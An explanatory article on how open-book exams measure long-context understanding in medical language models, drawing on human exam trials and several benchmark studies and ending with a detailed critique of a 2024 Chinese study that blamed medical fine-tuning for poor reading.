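# Open-book exams as a test of long-context understanding in medical language models

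## What is an open-book exam for a language model?

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and then produces text in response to a prompt; ChatGPT runs on one. In an open-book exam, the model receives each question together with text that contains the evidence needed to answer it, whereas in a closed-book exam it receives only the question and has to rely on what it learned in training. In medicine, the supplied text may be a guideline page, a textbook or a patient's whole record, and it is meant to make the score reflect reading more than recall. Researchers have drawn strong conclusions from such scores. For example, *Fine-Tuning Medical Language Models for Enhanced Long-Contextual Understanding and Domain Expertise* (2024) claims that medical models did worse than general ones on a Chinese open-book exam.

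*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares a model that answers without outside text to a student in a closed-book exam, who has to memorise everything beforehand. In the paper's open-book exam, the student can consult a large collection of text but has to find the right page. The paper calls the easier task, where the right page is provided, reading comprehension. *CONSENS* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) uses "open-book question answering" more loosely, for any task where the model has to answer from a text supplied with the question. If a search program first picks out a few passages and the model sees only those, engineers call the search step retrieval.

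### Tokens, context windows and stored knowledge

Models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 60,000 tokens are roughly 45,000 words. The ratio varies by model and language, so the same patient record can take up more tokens in one model than in another.

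The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", separate from the text the model was trained on. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) list the windows of fourteen models that they tested in September 2026. These range from 128,000 tokens to 1.05 million, with Google's two medical models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, at the small end. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, takes a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* The size of the window determines only whether the record fits, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the input grows.

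Stored knowledge is what a model learned in training and can use without being given it in the prompt. It sits in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Roberts and colleagues measured stored knowledge in T5, a Google model trained mostly to fill gaps in sentences. They trained it a little further on question-and-answer pairs, then asked it quiz-league questions with no text attached. Accuracy rose with size, from 29.1% for the smallest version (220 million parameters) to 50.1% for the largest (11 billion). Extra training on filling in missing names and dates raised the largest version's score to 60.5%. A model can therefore store many facts, but Roberts and colleagues also pointed out that there is no guarantee it learned a given fact, that it doesn't show where an answer came from, and that it makes up plausible answers when it is uncertain. These are good reasons to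 put the guideline in the prompt when asking about drug doses.

A medical model is a language model that has had further training on medical data, such as research articles, hospital notes or exam questions. A general model has not had this training. Further training on medical text should add medical facts to the model's stored knowledge, but its effect on the ability to read a long document is much less obvious. The open-book exams are meant to measure that effect.

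### One question asked three ways

In an invented case, a patient weighs 70 kg, has badly failing kidneys and has developed a clot in a leg vein. What dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, should the doctor order?

This is a closed-book question when it is asked without a reference text, and it tests recall. The model must have learned that the usual treatment is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight twice a day, and that doctors give it only once a day when the kidneys are failing this badly. The answer is 70 mg once a day. A model that learned the usual dose but not the exception will double the daily amount.

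In the open-book version, the guideline page comes before the question. The page gives both doses and the level of kidney function at which the lower one applies. The model has to pick the right dose and multiply it by 70, which a model that had never encountered the drug could do by reading the passage. But a model that already has the dose in its parameters can give the same answer without using the page.

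For the third version, bury the same page in a 60,000-token patient record, about 150 printed pages, and ask only what dose "this patient" should have. This morning's weight is in a nursing note. A weight of 84 kg from an admission three years ago is in there too, and the kidney result is in a table of laboratory values a hundred pages further on. The model has to find the guideline page, the current weight and the kidney result, ignore the old weight, and put the pieces together. Researchers call this ability long-context understanding: finding, combining and reasoning from information spread over a long input. (Had the question still given the weight and the state of the kidneys, the model would have had only one page to find, which is a good deal easier.)

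Asking all three versions is far more informative than asking only one. A model that fails the first and passes the second almost certainly used the page. If it then fails the third, the long input is the problem, because the second version showed that the model can apply the rule. Passing all three is harder to interpret, because the model may have recalled the dosing rule each time, though it could not have recalled this patient's weight.

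*NanoKnow* (2026) tested several sizes of a small open model, nanochat, on the same general-knowledge questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Every size did much better with the passage. The larger models scored higher than the smaller ones without it, and their relative gain from it was smaller. These were small models and the questions were not medical, but the same thing could easily happen with a medical model. The more medicine it can already recall, the less an open book can add to its score, so a small gain would not be a sign of poor reading.

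### Why closed-book medical exams stopped being enough

For years the standard test of a medical language model has been MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with companion sets from mainland China and Taiwan. It is now nearly always used as a closed-book exam, but it was originally open-book. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MedQA, supplied 18 English medical textbooks with the questions so that a machine would have the same books as a medical student. Two doctors checked a sample of 100 US questions and found enough evidence in the books to answer 88 of them.

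The models of the day could read only 512 tokens at a time, which is less than a chapter, so a search program had to choose paragraphs from the 18 books. For 68 of 100 sampled US questions, the doctors found no useful evidence in the 25 paragraphs it ranked highest. The best system, BioBERT, scored 36.7% on the US questions, where guessing would give 25%. BioBERT was an early medical model made by training Google's BERT further on research articles. This medical training did not always raise scores. In the smaller size, BioBERT got 34.1% on the US questions and plain BERT got 34.3%, although BioBERT led by 41.1% to 33.3% on the Taiwanese questions, which were translated into English.

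As models grew, testers stopped supplying the textbooks. The English textbooks total 12.7 million tokens, still more than twelve times the size of a million-token context window. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues ran all 1,273 US test questions closed-book, with no retrieval, browsing or tools, for *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, got 96.86% right. Vals AI had already stopped running the exam on new models, according to a notice on its *MedQA* leaderboard, last updated in April 2026. The top three models there are OpenAI's o1 at 96.52%, GPT 5.1 at 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 96.37%. On the company's sample of 2,000 questions, first and third place are three questions apart.

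Smaller models score nearly as well. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, scored 91.9%, against an expert benchmark of 87%. They use the word "saturation" only for the licensing exam. On MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model scored 83.8%, below the experts' 90%. Developers also still use MedQA. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a new medical model, includes it among six tests.

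People disagree about what a near-perfect exam score measures. Nananukul and Kejriwal took three sets of exam questions, including MedQA, and removed the answer options, so that the models had to write the answer themselves. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two medical models lost the most. Some drop is to be expected, since anyone finds a question harder without the options, and there is no human score for comparison. But the result does mean that much of the multiple-choice score depends on seeing the right answer among the options. They also showed the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models did so for about a quarter of the questions, a sign that they may have seen those questions in training. Multiple-choice accuracy was only 7.4 points lower on the questions a model could not reconstruct, so memorised questions probably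 explain only a small part of the scores.

Closed-book questions don't test whether a model can use a document. Doctors work from guidelines and patient records, and records are very different from exam questions. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) counted the medical concepts in both and found many more in real clinical notes, where much of the detail is irrelevant to the decision at hand. Harder closed-book questions would give the strongest models room to improve again, but they would still test stored knowledge. Researchers have therefore returned to open-book exams, now that context windows are large enough to hold a whole record.

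### From a score to a claim

An open-book score is easier to judge against chance level, the score expected from guessing among the answer options. Chance level is 25% with four options and about 33% when the options are "yes", "no" and "maybe". The 36.7% score from 2020 was therefore less than 12 points above the 25% chance level.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If two models score differently on a reading test, the main reason should be that one reads better. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 53.4% of the papers behind them offered any evidence on construct validity.

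Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance on the real task. Psychologists, for example, check a depression questionnaire by comparing its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses. Alaa and colleagues use this example and made the same kind of check on MedQA by comparing models' scores with their performance on hospital records. They also stress that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test, so a score that is good evidence for a modest claim can be worthless for an ambitious one.

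Suppose a general model scores 80% on an open-book exam and a medical model scores 65%, and the testers conclude that medical training makes a model worse at reading long patient records. Their conclusion depends on a chain of inferences, starting with the marking. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Command R+ scores 2.65% on MedQA, far below chance. Ignorance alone can't explain that score, and Vals AI reports that the model struggled to give its answers in the required format. Llama 4 Maverick scores 43.3% on the same leaderboard but 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests. The two used different samples of MedQA questions, but that can hardly account for a 46-point gap, so something in the set-up must have contributed.

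If the marks are accurate, the next question is whether they reflect how well the model read the supplied text. Bean and colleagues advise anyone whose test happens to require background knowledge to measure that knowledge separately and adjust for it. For an open-book exam, this means asking the same questions without the supplied text. Otherwise, the 80% could come from a model that reads well or from one that already knew most of the answers.

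The ranking also has to be fair. A medical model built from a two-year-old general model will probably lose to this year's best general model, regardless of its medical training. If a record fits in one model's context window but not another's, the exam is not the same for both. Chance can also affect the ranking. Nananukul and Kejriwal could not distinguish between their four leading models on any of their tests after accounting for sampling error, and only 16% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review accounted for it at all.

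The last step, from the exam to medical work, depends on criterion validity. Freyer and colleagues note that exam questions assume the information supplied is enough to choose an answer, while a real record may not contain enough to decide. In the enoxaparin case, the only weight on file might be the one from three years ago, and the right response would be to ask someone to weigh the patient.

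## How does opening the book change what an exam measures?

The best-controlled evidence comes from human test-takers. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies specialists in internal medicine and re-examines them during their careers. Doctors had complained that a closed-book exam is nothing like practice, where they look things up. But if everyone can look up the answers, an exam might no longer separate good doctors from weak ones, or it might become a test of how well they search.

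### Doctors with a reference work

Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, tested these worries in a randomised trial. They gave 825 doctors the same 120 questions, in two modules of 60, and randomly assigned each doctor to a closed-book or open-book exam, with either the usual time or 15 extra minutes. Doctors taking the open-book exam could use UpToDate, an online reference work that most of them already used at work. Kuehn (2017), who covered the trial for Medscape, gives the time limits as 2 hours and 2 hours 15 minutes. These must apply to each module, because 120 questions at the closed-book pace would take more than two and a half hours.

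Doctors spent an average of 79.2 seconds on a question without UpToDate and 110.3 seconds with it. They opened it for 45% of the questions, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017). If all the extra time went on those questions, using UpToDate added a little over a minute to each one on average.

The trial's main concern was item discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Lipner and colleagues calculated it with item response theory, which assigns each candidate an ability, θ, and each question a curve showing how the chance of a right answer rises with ability. A common form of the curve is:

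P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, the steepness of the curve. If a is zero, strong and weak candidates do equally well, so the question can't be used to tell them apart.

Mean discrimination was 0.34 closed-book and 0.39 open-book. Under this formula, a discrimination of 0.34 means that on a question of average difficulty, a doctor one standard deviation above the average has a 58% chance of being right, compared with 42% for a doctor one standard deviation below. At 0.39, the gap grows from about 17 points to about 19. The improvement is small, but the fear had been that discrimination would fall. Kuehn reports that the more skilled doctors benefited more from the open book. A likely reason is that a doctor with a spare minute still has to know what to look up and recognise the relevant paragraph.

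Lipner and colleagues also checked how many separate abilities were needed to explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. One factor dominated, with or without UpToDate. A total score is only easy to interpret if it reflects one ability. If the open book had turned half the questions into tests of searching, two doctors could both score 70% for opposite reasons, one by searching well with little knowledge and the other by knowing a lot but searching badly. An analysis of the exam answers should then show two factors.

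The single factor is reassuring but not conclusive. No doctor sat both versions, so nobody could check whether doctors ranked the same on each. A single factor would also appear if the doctors who search well were mostly those who know a lot. ABIM (2017) concluded only that the exam "did not become solely a measure" of retrieval skills. The board funded the trial and employed three of its authors. The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and only 54% of those surveyed said they had enough time to look things up.

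ABIM nevertheless announced that doctors could use UpToDate in its real exams from 2018. In a more critical editorial that Kuehn quotes, Steven Weinberger of the American College of Physicians argued that it is more important for an exam to find and help close gaps in knowledge that matter to a doctor's practice than for its questions to discriminate well.

Time pressure was a bigger problem when certificates were at stake. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification Examination* (2018) analysed the results of 546 doctors who took a subspecialty exam between 2013 and 2016, some with reference material and some without. After adjustment for their original certification scores, doctors with references averaged 534 points, compared with 473 for doctors without them. But those with references were 13.47 times more likely to finish a section with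 less than a minute left, and an exam that people barely finish is partly a test of speed.

### Facts and understanding

Some questions are easier to look up than others. In 2020, because of the pandemic, Imperial College London had its medical students sit their exams at home with full internet access. In *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021) compared the 337 second-year students who took this open-book exam with the 320 who took the closed-book exam in 2019. Each exam had 128 multiple-choice questions and allowed about a minute per question. Two of the researchers sorted the questions by whether they required only recalling a fact or also understanding or applying something.

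The average score on recall questions was 73.0% closed-book and 88.7% open-book, compared with 70.4% and 84.4% on the other questions. The odds of a right answer were about 2.9 times higher with the book open for recall questions and about 2.3 times higher for the rest. Davies and colleagues had predicted that recall scores would rise more, because a student who needs to know which receptor a drug acts on knows what to type into a search engine. They were less sure why scores on the other questions rose nearly as much. One of their suggestions is that students often get such questions wrong because they can't remember a fact they need, not because they can't reason with it.

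The comparison has serious confounds. The students were different people, and only 16 questions appeared in both years. Nobody supervised the 2020 exam, and students had six weeks' notice of the change, so they may have revised differently. The difference of 1.7 percentage points between the two kinds of question (a gain of 15.7 against 14.0) is particularly fragile. Scores varied so much from question to question that the choice of questions alone could easily have produced it.

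Sam, Reid and Amin (2020) describe in *High‐stakes, remote‐access, open‐book examinations* how Imperial's final-year students also sat open-book exams that year. Davies and colleagues report that the final-year students' median mark was the same as the year before. Final-year papers test how students apply knowledge to patients, so this fits the idea that the internet mostly helps with facts, but these students were also more experienced exam-takers.

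Looking things up can also go wrong, because people may become more certain without finding the right answer. *Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?* describes an experiment in which 33 junior doctors took a closed-book test and then searched Google for the answers to the questions they had missed or been unsure about. They got 59% of these right and 33% wrong, and were unsure about 8%, compared with 40% on the first test.

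### The same drug questions for doctors and a model

To compare people and models directly, both must take the same exam with and without the book. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison between family doctors and AMIE, a medical system that Google built on its Gemini models. They wrote 600 multiple-choice questions from British and American drug references, and pharmacists corrected them and rated their difficulty. Three family doctors in each country answered the questions first from memory and then with the relevant drug label.

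| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, easier questions | 46.5% | 67.4% |
| AMIE, easier questions | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Doctors, harder questions | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| AMIE, harder questions | 50.6% | 57.9% |

Doctors and AMIE gained almost the same amount from the open book, about 21 points on the easier questions and 6 or 7 on the harder ones. This does not establish that an open book does the same thing for both, because the conditions differed. The doctors received the right label, while AMIE had to find it in the full drug references. The questions were also ones that Gemini had failed to answer without the label, which lowers AMIE's closed-book score and makes its gain look larger. The sample was also small, with only six doctors. The modest open-book scores are a more robust finding. Even with the right label in front of them, the doctors got a third of the easier questions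 wrong.

### Models with the whole set of flow charts

Models can gain much more than 21 points if the supplied text sets out how to solve the problem. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test called ClinGuide-MT from diagnostic flow charts in guidelines and textbooks. The first step in a chart might be to establish whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic, which determines the next examination. Each case leaves out the last few findings on the path. The model has to request them one at a time from a second language model and give its conclusion when it has enough information.

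In the closed-book version, the model has to know from training which findings matter. In the open-book version, it also receives all 59 flow charts from a textbook, word for word, including the one that fits the case. Four models, all from 2025, took both versions:

| Model | Three findings missing: closed-book | Three findings missing: open-book | Four findings missing: closed-book | Four findings missing: open-book |
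|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.7% | 88.4% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 38.1% | 71.1% | 33.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.2% | 78.4% | 31.7% | 80.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.1% | 56.5% | 29.5% | 54.2% |

Much of the gain came from asking better questions. When three findings were missing, GPT-5-mini collected all of them in a third of the closed-book cases and 70% of the open-book cases. With the book, it was right 98% of the time when it collected every finding and followed the order of the chart. Most of its remaining errors came in cases where it stopped before collecting all the findings. No textbook contains an individual patient's findings, so a model has to ask for them even in an open-book exam.

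Huang and colleagues warn that these scores are close to an upper bound, and they expect an open book to help less in practice. They made the cases from the same charts, in the same wording, so a model mostly has to match the case to the right chart and follow the branches. Real guidelines are longer and messier, and a doctor often has to decide which one applies.

Opening the book also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3-30B beat the much smaller Qwen3-4B by 6 points on the closed-book cases with three missing findings. It lost by 7 points when those cases were open-book, and by 16 on open-book cases with four missing findings. A hospital that planned to supply the charts would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the closed-book scores.

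*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports a similar jump on a test of medical calculations. GLM-4.6V's score on 1,100 questions rose from 51.9% to 81.5% when the prompt included the formula. Further guidance on how to work through the problem added only half a percentage point. The closed-book version therefore largely tested whether the model remembered the formula.

### Study notes or a blank sheet

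The supplied text was much less tidy in an experiment with NotebookLM, a Google tool that uses retrieval to answer questions from uploaded documents. Lin and Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, gave it 121 dermatology questions in the style of the US licensing exam, three times each, in December 2024. In one condition they uploaded 884 pages of study notes written by medical students. In the other they uploaded a blank sheet of paper, because NotebookLM required at least one document.

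Lin and Cho scored NotebookLM on its majority answer from the three attempts at each question. It got 74.4% with the notes and 66.9% with the blank sheet, a difference that could be due to chance. But with the blank sheet it failed to choose an answer in 38 of 363 attempts, compared with 2 with the notes, even though Lin and Cho asked up to three times per attempt. When they left out the 22 questions affected, the blank-sheet score rose to 77.8%, slightly above the score with the notes.

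It is hard to know which figure is more accurate. Lin and Cho consider two explanations for the omitted questions. The model may have been unable to answer them, so excluding them would overstate its accuracy. Alternatively, NotebookLM may have withheld answers because the blank page didn't support them, and counting those as wrong would understate what the model could answer. A baseline with no document at all would avoid the problem, but NotebookLM didn't allow one.

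The effect of the notes varied between questions. In the second-easiest of five difficulty bands, the score rose from 71.1% with the blank sheet to 89.5% with the notes. In the second-hardest, it fell from 69.2% to 57.7%, although that is a drop of only three questions. Lin and Cho suspect that the search step explains the difference. An easier question might describe a rash with a dusky centre and a lighter ring, which closely matches the textbook description of one disease. A harder one might describe blisters and crusts without a phrase that points to a particular disease, so the software may fetch the wrong pages. The notes also made the answers more consistent from one attempt to the next, which would happen if the software kept finding the same passages, whether or not they were the right ones.

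### Where the comparison with people holds

At Imperial, opening the book raised scores on factual questions somewhat more than scores on questions that tested understanding. The same pattern seems to hold for models as long as the text supplies facts and leaves the reasoning to the reader. AMIE's results fit this pattern, but ClinGuide-MT's don't, because the flow charts also contain much of the reasoning. Anyone interpreting an open-book gain, for a student or a model, has to consider how much of the reasoning the text contains.

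The lessons about searching apply only to models that have to search. Davies and colleagues advise examiners to make answers harder to look up, for example by giving a haemoglobin value instead of stating that the patient is anaemic. The same change could cause a retrieval system that relies on matching words to miss the right passage, and a model given the wrong passages may be misled much as the junior doctors were by Google. But in many open-book exams, the testers put the right passage in the prompt, so the exam doesn't test searching, the step where a doctor's knowledge is most useful.

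For this reason, the finding of a single factor should not be applied to models. Doctors probably develop knowledge and the ability to use a reference work together over years of training. But a model that is better at one can be worse at the other, as the reversal between the two Qwen models suggests. Four models are far too few to repeat Lipner and colleagues' analysis, but until someone does it with many more, there is no good reason to assume that a model's closed-book and open-book scores measure the same ability.

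Time limits also matter less for a model than for a doctor. A doctor has to decide whether a question is worth the time it takes to search, and doctors in the ABIM trial chose not to search on more than half of the questions. A model given a text in its prompt has to process all of it for every question, whether or not it helps, so its closest equivalent to time pressure is the length of the input.

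Models also lose marks by failing to choose an option in multiple-choice questions, which doctors who know the answer rarely do. NotebookLM sometimes did this, so its low score with the blank sheet does not necessarily mean it lacked the knowledge. The same is true of Command R+'s low score on MedQA.

Open-book and closed-book performance is easier to compare in models than in people, though. Davies and colleagues had to compare two different year groups on two mostly different exams. A tester can give one model the same questions with and without the text, in separate sessions so that the first attempt cannot influence the second. A model also can't prepare less because it expects an open-book exam, as 43% of the doctors surveyed after the ABIM trial said they would.

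## What did the 2024 Chinese medical open-book exam show?

In July 2024, Qimin Yang and four colleagues at Macao Polytechnic University reported that medical language models understood long inputs worse than general ones, and they attributed this to the medical training. They presented the paper, *Fine-Tuning Medical Language Models for Enhanced Long-Contextual Understanding and Domain Expertise*, at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A journal version followed in June 2025, with essentially the same scores and more detail about the marking. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are not a basis for judging today's models. The reasoning is still worth examining because another open-book exam could easily have the same flaws.

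### The exam and its scores

Yang and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions, some with several correct answers, from six kinds of Chinese exam. Four were for physicians, nurses, pharmacists and medical technicians, and the other two covered professional knowledge and entry to postgraduate study. Each prompt contained the knowledge needed to answer, followed by the question. Yang and colleagues instructed the model to answer only from that information and to output the correct option directly.

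The researchers tested six medical models and, for comparison, five general ones. They chose the medical models from the ranking for a large closed-book test that Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *CMB* (2023). Two of the researchers had helped build one of these models, IvyGPT. Some of the open-book questions may come from the CMB test, which covers the same six kinds of exam, but the researchers do not name a source.

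Yang and colleagues then trained the medical models further on Alpaca Chinese, a public set of everyday requests with example answers, and gave them the exam again.

| Model | Type | Score | Score after extra general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | General | 75.76% | – |
| GLM-4 | General | 68.20% | – |
| GPT-4 | General | 57.72% | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General | 41.28% | – |
| DeepSeek (a small version) | General | 37.52% | – |
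| PULSE | Medical | 34.65% | 34.50% |
| DISC-MedLLM | Medical | 33.36% | 28.54% |
| WiNGPT2 | Medical | 32.71% | 38.94% |
| IvyGPT | Medical | 32.33% | 40.48% |
| HuatuoGPT | Medical | 11.22% | 16.20% |
| HuatuoGPT-II | Medical | 4.73% | 18.23% |

Every general model beat every medical one in the first round. Qwen-max and GLM-4, chosen for their strong Chinese, also beat GPT-4 comfortably, so some of the difference in scores probably reflects how well the models handle Chinese.

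The extra training helped four medical models, most of all HuatuoGPT-II, which gained 13.5 points. PULSE's score barely changed, and DISC-MedLLM lost 4.8 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that these two had already received a good balance of general and medical data, which the extra training upset. They offer no evidence for this, and it makes their theory hard to test because they can take a rise in score as proof that a model lacked general data and a fall as proof that it had enough.

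The journal abstract also says that the retrained IvyGPT and WiNGPT2 overtook "several general models of larger parameter scales". In the table they overtook only one, the small DeepSeek.

### Mixing general and medical data

In the next experiment, which was better controlled, Yang and colleagues trained each of four sizes of Qwen1.5, a family of general models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on five mixtures of general and medical question-and-answer pairs. The general pairs came from Alpaca Chinese, and the medical pairs came from sources such as books, online forums and partner hospitals. The table gives model size in billions of parameters.

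| General to medical data | 1.8B | 4B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 39.02% | 52.53% | 62.96% | 68.81% |
| 4:1 | 38.67% | 52.63% | 62.27% | 68.53% |
| 1:1 | 37.58% | 51.14% | 60.42% | 68.10% |
| 1:4 | 33.38% | 49.96% | 59.96% | 65.12% |
| 1:9 | 33.73% | 49.51% | 59.65% | 64.85% |

Scores fall as the medical share of the mixture rises. The top and bottom rows differ by 3.0 to 5.3 points, depending on model size. Model size matters far more, since the largest model scores about 30 points higher than the smallest on any mixture.

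Finally, they trained the 7B model on increasing amounts of medical data, with no general data at all according to the 2024 paper.

| Training pairs | 10k | 20k | 50k | 70k | 80k | 90k | 100k | 200k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 57.60% | 55.08% | 53.64% | 54.83% | 51.71% | 53.41% | 58.71% | 56.12% |

The model's score mostly drifts down until 80,000 pairs, jumps by 5.3 points between 90,000 and 100,000, and then falls again. The model did worse with 200,000 pairs than with 10,000. Yang and colleagues describe an unsettled start, then a "steady upward trend" that levels off at a "data saturation point", but this pattern is hard to see in the scores. The journal version nevertheless recommends using about 100,000 pairs, based on one high score.

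The paper concludes from these results that reading ability and medical expertise are almost a trade-off, and that developers should keep a good share of general data in the training mix.

### Two scores below chance

HuatuoGPT and HuatuoGPT-II scored lower than a model that read nothing and guessed. With four options and one right answer, a guesser can earn its 25% only on questions where it gives a usable letter. If f is the share of such questions and the model guesses on all of them, its expected score is:

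score = f × 25%

For HuatuoGPT-II, f = 4.73 / 25, or about 19%. If it did better than guessing, it must have given a usable letter even less often. The same calculation gives 45% for HuatuoGPT. Like Command R+'s score on MedQA, both models' scores are too low for inability alone to explain, unless something in the text repeatedly led them to wrong options.

Questions with several right answers lower the score expected from guessing. In CMB, the model has to name every right option and no others. Five options allow 31 possible combinations, so picking one at random succeeds about 3% of the time, and a model that always gives a single letter scores zero on these questions. If a share m of the questions are like this and the model always guesses a single letter, its expected score with four options is (1 − m) × 25%. That equals 4.73% when m is about 81%. With five options, m would have to be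 about 76%. Yang and colleagues do not report the share, so most of the questions could have been of this kind, though that would be unusual for a medical exam.

Even that would not fully explain HuatuoGPT-II's result. In *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the model on both papers of China's 2023 pharmacist licensing exam. Without the book, the 7B version correctly answered about 15% of the multiple-answer questions in each paper. This is a poor score, but three times what the model scored with the book open.

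### Right answers in the wrong form

The journal version gives a much simpler explanation. The prompt asked for the option alone, but some models discussed the options first. Yang and colleagues marked any answer that broke the instruction as wrong, and they found that HuatuoGPT-II's answers often did.

The paper includes one question in full. The supplied text is a string of unrelated facts on subjects from HIV to mania, about 300 words long in English translation. One sentence lists five signs of tuberculous uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. The question asks which of five options are signs of this disease, and all five are. WiNGPT2 answered ABCDE. PULSE, DISC-MedLLM and HuatuoGPT answered D, and IvyGPT answered CDE. HuatuoGPT-II wrote out all five signs in words but gave no letters, so under the marking rule it did no better than the three models that found only one sign.

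HuatuoGPT-II's tendency to write explanations is unsurprising given its training. Chen and colleagues turned more than five million medical documents into questions and answers to train it, using a prompt that asked for comprehensive, informative responses.

HuatuoGPT-II's closed-book scores also suggest that the format explains its low score. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that the 7B version scored 59.00% on CMB, and the larger versions scored higher. Chen and colleagues got 60.39% with the 7B version. Even if HuatuoGPT-II had ignored the supplied text, it could have used stored knowledge to score far above 5% on similar questions. A likely reason for the difference is that Wang, Chen and colleagues used a program to extract the chosen option from whatever the model wrote, which is more forgiving.

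The researchers had seen a similar result themselves. BianQue-2, another medical model, got 3.92% on their multiple-choice questions but came second among the medical models at discussing patient cases. They concluded that it was bad at multiple-choice questions and at following instructions.

Two other medical models also scored lower on the open-book exam than on CMB. DISC-MedLLM dropped from 39.76% to 33.36%, and IvyGPT from 38.54% to 32.33%. Even GPT-4 dropped slightly, from 59.46% to 57.72%. The two exams may have used different questions, so the comparison is rough. But if the supplied text contained the answers, GPT-4 should have scored much higher with it. Perhaps the open-book questions were harder, or the strict marking lowered GPT-4's score too.

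Yang and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that a model that ignores an instruction has failed to understand its input. The argument has some merit, and both versions of the paper discuss instruction following alongside long-context understanding. But the instruction was one short request placed right before the question, so ignoring it is a different failure from missing a kidney result a hundred pages into a patient record.

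### Was medical training to blame?

Even if every mark were fair, the gap between general and medical models would be weak evidence against medical training, because the two groups differed in so many other ways. Yang and colleagues say they compared models "with similar parameters", but in the journal version they acknowledge that most of the general models were much larger and say they added the small DeepSeek model for fairness. That model beat the best medical model by only 2.9 points.

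A better comparison for HuatuoGPT-II would have been Baichuan2, the general model that Chen and colleagues built it from. Later work has made such comparisons, for example between Google's Gemma and MedGemma models in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but warned against attributing this to medical training when the models also differ in generation and scale.

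The paper's Qwen1.5 experiments are the strongest evidence against its conclusion. The 7B model trained only on medical data scored at least 51.71%, well above all six medical models and above GPT-3.5-Turbo. The 14B model, trained on nine parts medical data to one part general, scored 64.85%, higher than GPT-4. If heavy medical training were enough to ruin a model's reading, these models should have done badly too, so something else must have caused the six medical models' low scores. They may have started from weaker general models, or their training may have taught them to answer in paragraphs.

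The smallest Qwen1.5 model is revealing as well. With 1.8 billion parameters and mostly general training data, it scored 39.02% and beat DeepSeek. It is possible that it read better, but it had also just practised on thousands of short requests and replies, while DeepSeek took the exam as it was. (The paper doesn't say how many pairs the mixtures contained, so "thousands" is a guess from the other experiment.)

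The journal version suggests that general data helps because it contains longer texts, such as articles and continuous dialogues. That may be true of general data as a whole, but the printed examples from Alpaca Chinese are short. In one, the task is to write a title for a one-sentence article. A model is unlikely to learn to read long documents from such examples, though it could well learn to follow instructions.

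Training might also harm reading in a way unrelated to medicine. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in irrelevant text and asked eight open models to retrieve it. Most did worse after ordinary training on requests and replies. When the researchers removed the markers that label the user's and the assistant's turns, the models recovered much of what they had lost. The researchers suspect that models learn to neglect supplied text because many training examples can be answered without any.

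The medical examples that Yang and colleagues print fit this description. In one, a patient asks about a cough and the model gives general advice, with no document to consult. Training on examples without documents could weaken a model's reading on any subject, while training on medical examples built around documents might not. But the effect is probably too small to explain the exam results. In the retrieval test, for example, Llama-2-13B-Chat found 92.1% of the target words with the markers and 95.8% without them.

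### Missing information

Neither version of the paper gives the length of the inputs, apart from the one printed question. If that question is typical, the exam barely tested the handling of long inputs. By the usual rule of thumb, 300 English words are about 400 tokens, and Chen and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-II on sequences of 4,096 tokens. According to the introduction, medical models forget a patient's symptoms after two or three rounds of dialogue, but the exam didn't test conversation, since every question stood alone.

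The study also has no baseline in which the models answer without the text. The journal version describes the score as roughly a weighted sum of reading ability and medical knowledge, but nobody can work out the weights without that baseline. If the description is right, HuatuoGPT-II's medical knowledge should have raised its score.

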